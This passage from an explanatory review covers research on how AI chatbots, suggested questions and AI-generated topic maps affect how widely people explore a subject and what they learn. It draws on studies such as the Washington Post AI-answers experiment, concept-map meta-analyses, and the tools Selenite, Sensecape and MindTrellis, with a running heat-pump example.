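| Summaries of two opinions | 3.54 | 8 min 52 s | 47.1% |
| Hint | 4.27 | 11 min 20 s | 47.0% |
| Hint with clickable links | 4.96 | 9 min 34 s | No significant gain over nothing |

People who saw links asked the most questions, but they typed only about two per topic themselves, less than half as many as people who saw a hint without links. This is the best evidence that clicking links replaces thinking up one's own questions. One participant, who relied on the links, said, "I didn't come up with new questions by myself."

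It is less clear whether the displacement did any harm. The experiment gives little reason to think that a hint works better than a summary of what each side believes, although Yamamoto concludes that hints encourage people to consider more perspectives than ready-made questions or explanations do. People who saw only the hint covered significantly more perspectives than people who got nothing extra, by about five percentage points. People who got the summaries covered just as many on average, though their gain wasn't statistically significant.

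Yamamoto measured what people wrote while the chatbot was still on the page, and didn't test their knowledge. The hint appeared only after the first answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would still respond to it after the twentieth answer.

In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) examined questions that assistants asked users in four collections of conversations. Only 17% to 28% of these questions invited the user to look for reasons, question an assumption or consider an alternative. Many of the rest asked for task details or just kept the conversation going, such as "Would you like me to continue?" People may not welcome a chatbot that makes them wonder, however.

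In a separate study, 50 Americans compared a direct answer with two kinds of question. They mostly preferred the direct answer, but more often said the curious question would make them want to keep thinking or asking. They were less receptive to questions when the user had asked for an explanation, as Ruth did. A company that chooses features by asking people which reply they prefer could therefore remove features that encourage exploration.

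### When the chatbot opens the conversation

To say that someone explored more widely, researchers need a measure of breadth. Counting topics is the simplest, but it treats a person who spent all day on one topic and glanced at three others the same as someone who divided the day equally among four. Shannon entropy, which comes from information theory, takes account of this. If pᵢ is the share of what a person viewed that belongs to topic i, then:

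H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The result is in bits. Raising 2 to the power of H gives the effective number of topics, which is how many equally viewed topics would produce the same entropy. Suppose Ruth reads eight pages about heat pumps:

| Pages on each topic | Entropy | Effective number of topics |
|---|---|---|
| 8 on running costs | 0 bits | 1 |
| 5 on running costs, 1 each on noise, insulation and radiators | 1.55 bits | 2.9 |
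| 2 each on running costs, noise, insulation and radiators | 2 bits | 4 |

*From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (Xie and Qi, 2026) uses entropy to compare a chatbot that starts the conversation with one that waits for the user. Xie and Qi work for Xiaohongshu, a Chinese lifestyle platform, and their 28 participants browsed feeds of its posts. About 80% of each feed covered two or three categories, such as food and fashion.

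For 14 people, a chatbot running Qwen3-VL-235B described what dominated the feed and offered three or four clickable options, such as more travel posts or a surprise. It asked at most one more question before mixing new posts into the feed. The other 14 had a chat panel with the same model, but it only displayed "How can I help you?" and waited.

Entropy rose by an average of 1.24 bits when the chatbot started the conversation and 0.43 bits when the user had to. These gains multiply the effective number of topics by about 2.4 and 1.35, respectively. With 14 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.1 bits, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But all the participants were between 19 and 34 and already used such feeds every day, and each tried the chatbot only once.

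Much of the difference may have come from getting people started. Only half of the people with a chatbot that waited for them to start opened it in the first five minutes, and four of the seven who didn't said they hadn't known what to say. When the chatbot spoke first, 13 of the 14 people began by clicking an option. Nine went on to a third round, and by then four of them were typing their own requests, as scaffolding should encourage.

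The entropy figures are weaker evidence of participants' curiosity than they seem, because they measure what people viewed in a feed where the chatbot replaced 20% to 30% of the posts at each refresh. Some of the gain therefore comes from the software changing the feed as requested. People also spent an average of 4.8 seconds on each new post, which was twice as long as they spent on the old ones but too short to learn much about an unfamiliar topic.

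### One person's breadth and everyone's

Suggestions could widen what each person reads while narrowing what people read as a group. Suppose 20 people each ask two questions about heat pumps, and all the questions are different. Together they explore 40 topics. If a search engine shows everyone the same four suggestions, and they all click those instead of asking their own questions, each person explores four topics rather than two, but the group also explores only four and misses unusual questions that might have been important.

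A large experiment at the Washington Post measured both kinds of breadth, though for AI answers without suggested questions. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed the searches of 37,561 readers on the newspaper's website in October and early November 2024, just before the Post launched its search tool, Ask The Post AI. All readers got the usual list of articles, and 10,922 of them also got an AI answer above it that cited up to five articles.

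The effective number of topics per reader was 5.55 with AI answers and 4.58 without them. For each group as a whole, it was 46.4 with AI answers and 44.4 without, out of 58 topics. The ten most popular topics also made up a smaller share of the AI group's reading, 36.7% compared with 41.1%. But two readers in the AI group tended to have more reading in common. This is possible because readers saw more of both the widely read topics and the obscure ones.

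However, Lee and colleagues counted every AI answer on the screen as read and inferred its topics from the articles it cited. An answer that cites five articles can add several topics to a reader's total even if the reader ignores it. When the researchers counted only the articles people opened, individual readers' breadth did not differ significantly between the groups, although the AI group as a whole still spread its reading more widely.

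The size of the individual gain is uncertain too. When Lee and colleagues sorted the articles into topics again with the same method but a different random starting point, the gain shrank from 0.97 topics to 0.32. They also left out readers who had seen fewer than two articles or answers, which kept 61% of the AI group but only 30% of the others, so the readers they compared may have differed in other ways.

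After a search, readers with AI answers were 11 percentage points more likely to search again without opening an article. Some may have been rewording a query that had failed, but others probably thought of a new question while reading the answer. A good answer may therefore prompt some further questions even without a list of suggestions.

### Browsing after people start using chatbots

In a preliminary draft, *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) used browsing records from across the web to study 4,394 members of a large American panel who started using chatbots regularly, mostly ChatGPT, between August 2023 and January 2024. They visited more distinct websites each week after they started than before. The increase shrank over time but was still there several weeks later.

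The chatbot may not have caused this, because, as Gholami and colleagues point out, people may turn to a chatbot just when they face a complicated task, such as planning a move, for which they would have visited many websites anyway. They caution against reading their results as proof of a single cause.

The researchers also studied 308 people whose browsing they recorded in more detail from May 2025. Chatbot users visited an average of 17.1 websites in sessions with only a search engine, 20.8 in sessions with both tools, and about six in sessions with only a chatbot. Chatbot-only sessions were much shorter, though, and after adjusting for session length and each person's habits, the researchers found no clear difference between them and search-only sessions. Sessions with both tools still covered about two more websites than search-only sessions. The low average for chatbot-only sessions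 is therefore not strong evidence that using a chatbot alone narrows exploration.

Gholami and colleagues found that sessions in which an AI overview appeared covered about two more websites than sessions without one. Agarwal and Sen's randomised experiment, however, found that overviews cut clicks by well over a third. The experiment is better evidence of the effect of overviews, because Google tends to show them for questions that take people to several websites anyway. Gholami and colleagues also counted every site in a session, including any unrelated to the question.

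### Many topics, one point of view

An earlier experiment, from 2024, points towards narrowing. Sharma and colleagues found that people tended to ask more one-sided questions when they searched by chatting with a language model, and Yamamoto cites the experiment as a reason for counting perspectives. For example, someone who already thinks heat pumps are a waste of money might ask why they fail in winter, then why they cost so much to run, and then why installers oversell them.

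This is consistent with the Washington Post results because the two experiments measured different things. Those three questions would count as three topics, so they would raise a score for topical breadth even though all three are aimed at the same verdict. One of Yamamoto's participants decided for or against each proposal first, then used the clickable links to look for support. Even when suggestions include the other side, people can click only the ones they like.

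Breadth also isn't the same as understanding. Suppose Ruth spends six of her eight pages on her original question about freezing air, going back each time an explanation doesn't quite make sense, and one page each on noise and running costs. Her entropy is about 1.06 bits, equivalent to about two topics read equally. If she had clicked through suggestions and read two pages on each of four topics, her entropy would have been 2 bits. Her focused reading is about half as broad by this measure, but it leaves her more likely to be able to explain to her neighbour how the heat gets indoors. The broader reading might serve her better if she were about to sign a contract with an installer, since it could include the page about radiators.

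## Does a topic map made by AI teach as well as one the learner builds?

A topic map shows a newcomer the breadth of a subject all at once. But the person or AI system that draws it has to choose which branches to include and what to put under each.

Ruth's map had five branches: the refrigerant cycle, air-source and ground-source models, running costs, noise, and insulation. Another tool might have organised the subject around her decision, with branches for whether her house is suitable, what a heat pump would cost, what it would be like to live with, and how it would affect the climate.

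| Subject | Ruth's map | A map organised around her decision |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigerant | A main branch, as part of how the machine works | Under climate, as a gas that can leak |
| Air-source and ground-source models | A main branch | Under cost |
| Insulation | A main branch | Under whether the house is suitable |
| Radiators | Missing | Under whether the house is suitable |

Ruth might conclude from her own map that the main choice is between air and ground, while the other map would suggest that her house matters more than the model. Everything on both maps is accurate, so checking facts would not reveal how differently they present the subject.

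If Ruth drew the map herself, she would have to make these choices and might learn a good deal from making them. But she would make them when she knew least about heat pumps, and she would probably leave out radiators too.

### Advance organisers

Psychologists were testing whether a ready-made framework helps people learn long before AI could produce one. In 1960, David Ausubel gave students a long passage about steel. Beforehand, some read a short introduction to general ideas about metals and alloys, while others read some history of the subject. The first group did better on a later test of the passage. Ausubel called this kind of introduction an advance organiser. He thought that people learn by fitting new ideas under broader ones they already have.

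Teachers later turned organisers into diagrams. Nesbit and Adesope's *Learning With Concept and Knowledge Maps* describes a 1984 meta-analysis of such diagrams. They improved comprehension slightly when used at the start of a lesson and somewhat more when used at the end. Students more often made the end-of-lesson diagrams themselves, which may explain the difference.

### Studying a map and building one

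In a 2006 meta-analysis, Nesbit and Adesope pooled 55 studies of concept maps with 5,818 participants. On average, studying a finished map improved learning by 0.37 standard deviations, and building or modifying one improved it by 0.82. Schroeder and colleagues later analyzed 142 comparisons and found averages of 0.43 for studying and 0.72 for building. By the later figures, the average person who studied a map would outscore about 67% of their comparison group, and the average builder about 76% of theirs.

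Students may learn more from building maps than from studying ready-made ones, but the later figures, which *MindTrellis* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites as evidence for this, don't show it. The builders and the people who studied finished maps were compared with groups doing different things. In the North American studies that Nesbit and Adesope examined most closely, the builders' comparison groups mostly attended lectures or class discussions, though some wrote texts or outlines. People who studied finished maps were compared with people who studied texts, outlines or lists.

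Suppose people who study a text learn 0.29 standard deviations more than people who sit through a lecture. People who study a map would then be 0.43 + 0.29 = 0.72 standard deviations ahead of the lecture audience, the same lead as people who build their own.

The measured benefit of concept maps depends heavily on the comparison group. Clearing House Unterricht's *Learning with concept maps* (2023) breaks down the results from Schroeder and colleagues by comparison group, combining the results for building maps and studying them.

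| What the comparison group used | Average advantage of maps, in standard deviations | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Lectures or discussions | 1.05 | 37 |
| Outlines | 0.48 | 8 |
| Lists | 0.43 | 13 |
| Texts they wrote themselves | 0.39 | 13 |
| Texts they studied | 0.29 | 44 |
| Something else | 0.57 | 27 |

Nesbit and Adesope found that building a map was only slightly better than writing a summary or an outline, and doubted that even this advantage was real. They suspected that much of the benefit came from map builders being more engaged than readers or listeners, rather than from the map itself. This fits the generation effect and suggests that Ruth might learn nearly as much by writing a page about heat pumps as by drawing a map of them.

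In an older meta-analysis, students gained more on average from maps prepared by teachers (0.59 standard deviations, three studies) than from maps they built themselves (0.42, 14 studies). Three studies are too few to show that teachers' maps are better, but the reversal is another reason not to rank the two methods by comparing separate averages.

### What finished maps can teach

The research doesn't settle whether building a map teaches better, but a finished map can help. In six studies, people who read a map remembered more of both the main ideas and the details than people who read a text with the same content. The gain was larger for the main ideas, which a newcomer probably needs first.

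Some researchers expected finished maps to help beginners most, because beginners have no structure of their own for the map to conflict with. Nesbit and Adesope found a clear benefit for students with weaker verbal skills. The few results for students with little prior knowledge, taken alone, did not show a statistically significant benefit, so the expectation about beginners is plausible but unproven.

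Most studies of finished maps tested recall, often by asking people to write down what they remembered. Nesbit and Adesope found too little evidence to say whether studying a map helps with transfer, which means applying what was learned to a new problem. Ruth might therefore remember that insulation is on the map but be unable to work out what it means for her draughty house.

The older results also don't fully apply to AI maps. Many AI maps are clickable, and in the few studies of maps with hyperlinks, people learned no more from them than from outlines with hyperlinks or other navigation aids. Nesbit and Adesope also excluded a result for a map that researchers had deliberately structured badly, because they wanted to compare reasonable ways of teaching. Their averages therefore describe maps that someone had tried to make well, and don't measure how much a poor AI map would help or harm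 a learner.

### How AI tools choose the branches

Some AI tools draw maps from documents, and others rely on the model's training. Google's NotebookLM, for example, answers questions about documents users upload and can also draw a mind map of the concepts in them. Li and colleagues point out that this map is a by-product of answering questions rather than something users build on.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Slides2MindMap*, describe how a language model can turn a course's slides into a mind map. The model first chooses the main branches using clues such as page titles and file details. It then works through groups of slides, adding concepts under those branches. The main branches stay fixed until a final round of revision, so an early choice affects where everything else goes.

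To test the method, Wang and colleagues had lecturers and teaching assistants draw maps for 24 university courses. One of their scores gives an AI map less credit for a concept that is at the wrong level:

credit = 1 − |level in expert's map / deepest level in that map − level in AI map / deepest level in that map|

If both maps have three levels and the expert puts radiators at level 1 but the AI puts them at level 3, the credit is 1 − |1/3 − 3/3|, or one third. Another score is based on which concepts lead to which others.

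A map can score well for structure without emphasising the right things. One measure counts a concept as a fault if it is attached directly to the centre and has nothing beneath it. A map that gave radiators their own branch, with no subtopics, would lose points even if radiators were the most important thing for Ruth to learn about. To score how well a map would teach, Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 in place of a human learner. That is a cheap way to compare many maps, but it can't show what a person would remember.

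### Baby strollers and robot vacuums

*Selenite* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) is a browser extension that uses GPT-4 to list things to consider when researching an unfamiliar choice. GPT-4 identifies the topic from a page's title and opening paragraphs, then lists about 20 criteria that people commonly consider, without looking them up. To widen the list, the extension repeatedly prompts GPT-4 for five more criteria that are different, more diverse and more important. It then labels each paragraph on the page with the criteria that paragraph covers and, at the end, suggests others to search for.

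In a test, 12 people each researched baby strollers and robot vacuums, using Selenite for only one of the two topics. They had two web pages to read for each topic and could then search for more. They wrote down the criteria they had learned about and why each one mattered.

People using Selenite wrote down an average of 12.9 valid criteria in 14 minutes, compared with 6.8 in 22 minutes without it. But Selenite's list was beside the page while they wrote, so the result shows how well they could use the list, not what they would have remembered after closing the browser.

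People also searched more on their own with Selenite, running about two searches per topic compared with 0.3 without it. A list of unfamiliar criteria may have given them ideas for what to look up. However, they knew researchers were watching, and the instructions invited them to search, so people browsing at home might not do the same.

### Three times as many concepts

Sensecape lets people arrange a chatbot's answers on a large canvas. If they click on an idea, Sensecape can generate subtopics, explanations or a list of 25 questions. They can also open a new canvas for any idea they want to explore further. Sensecape used GPT-3.5 for chat and GPT-4 for its other features.

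Suh, Min and colleagues (2023) compared Sensecape with a simpler tool that had an ordinary chatbot beside a canvas. Twelve people spent 20 minutes with each tool preparing a talk, one on AI and the future of work and the other on global warming and the economy. Their canvases contained an average of 68.3 relevant concepts with Sensecape and 22.8 with the simpler tool. Their Sensecape maps also had more levels, 4.3 compared with 2.6.

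These counts are weak evidence of what people learned. Participants created about as many boxes with Sensecape as with the simpler tool (26.8 and 23.5), so the main difference was how many concepts each box contained. Sensecape put the model's answers straight onto the canvas, while the simpler tool left them in the chat until someone moved them. The higher concept count may reflect where the software put its text. People could also add a level just by double-clicking a box.

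Nine of the 12 participants preferred Sensecape for understanding a topic in depth. For a broad understanding, six preferred the simpler tool and five preferred Sensecape. One participant found the three-dimensional overview of the canvases too much: "I think we are not meant to think in three dimensions." Suh and colleagues collected these opinions but did not test anyone's knowledge afterwards.

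### A map that people could edit

MindTrellis is designed to let people build a topic map with AI. It runs mainly on GPT-4o and draws a map from documents the user uploads. Users can ask it questions, add their own ideas, move things around or have it expand a branch. When someone types a new idea, the software works out where it belongs and adds it.

To test it, Li and colleagues asked 12 students to make slides about climate change and AI ethics from sets of five or six Wikipedia articles. Each student used MindTrellis for one topic and a comparison tool for the other, with 20 minutes for each. The comparison tool found information in the same way and turned its answers into diagrams, but the students couldn't change the diagrams. The table gives the median ratings out of 7.

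| What students rated | Editable map | Fixed map |
|---|---|---|
| Help with organising information | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| Ease of use | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| Help with understanding the topic | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Frustration or feeling overwhelmed (lower is better) | 1.0 | 3.5 |

The researchers report an effect size of 0.883 for each of the first three ratings. This is the highest value their test can give with 12 people, so every student must have rated the editable map higher on all three. Although the study is very small, this agreement is good evidence that students of this kind prefer MindTrellis to the comparison tool.

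The study is weaker evidence that students preferred MindTrellis because they could edit the map. With the comparison tool, students had to transfer each answer to a separate screen to see a diagram. One complained that space was limited and that they couldn't zoom freely, and another found it overwhelming to see everything at once. MindTrellis added branches gradually and suggested what to explore next, which could have reduced frustration even if nobody had edited anything. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the tools differed in more than one way.

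The students who added their own ideas also tended to draw on what they already knew. One with a background in finance connected greenhouse gas emissions to investment decisions, and another added concepts from an earlier course. Ruth knows very little about heat pumps, so she would have less to add. She could still rearrange the branches as she learned, which might help her understand how they fit together.

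Nobody tested the students' knowledge, immediately or later, and no experts graded their slides. The ratings can't replace a test, because learners can misjudge what helps them, as the English pupils did with the chatbot. The study also can't show whether an AI map teaches as well as one the learner builds, because everyone started with AI. Comparing the two would require another group who drew maps from the same articles without AI, and a test some weeks later that everyone took without any maps.

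### Would a learner notice a missing branch?

An omission is hard to spot on a map that looks complete. Selenite's developers compared its lists of criteria for ten topics with the criteria on the top five Google results for each. On average, the lists contained 95% of the criteria on those pages, ranging from 84% for deep learning software to 100% for several household products. A current model might do better. However, the check could not detect criteria missing from both the lists and the web pages.

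In a separate study with eight people, three worried at first that Selenite might have left out something important. All eight knew they could ask it for more criteria, but none did. One said he "wouldn't mind at all" if it missed minor ones. That is reasonable if the missing criteria are minor, but a newcomer can't tell whether they are.

Liu and colleagues also warn that an incomplete list could make people overlook information on the page itself. Once people trusted Selenite's labels, they tended to read only the paragraphs whose labels interested them. A criterion missing from the list would have no label, so a map without radiators could lead Ruth to skip the one paragraph that mentioned them.

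People also miss things when they explore a topic without a map. Four of the eight people used Selenite to revisit a subject they had already researched, and all four found something they had overlooked. One had been choosing a mattress to share with his partner and had never considered how much it would move when the other person turned over.

A misplaced branch may be even harder to notice than a missing one. When MindTrellis users asked for a change to the map, the software made it exactly as they intended about 78% of the time. They could spot a mistake because they knew what they had asked for, although they typically noticed only after the map had changed. When an AI tool draws the whole map, Ruth has no specific result in mind to compare it with. If the tool put insulation under noise, she might assume that insulation is mainly for keeping a heat pump quiet.

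The user tests of Selenite, Sensecape and MindTrellis did not include maps with a branch deliberately removed or misplaced. To test this, researchers could give some people a complete map and others the same map without an important branch, then ask everyone what else they would want to know. Half of each group could sketch their own map before seeing the AI's. Even a poor sketch might help, because they could ask about any difference between the two maps.
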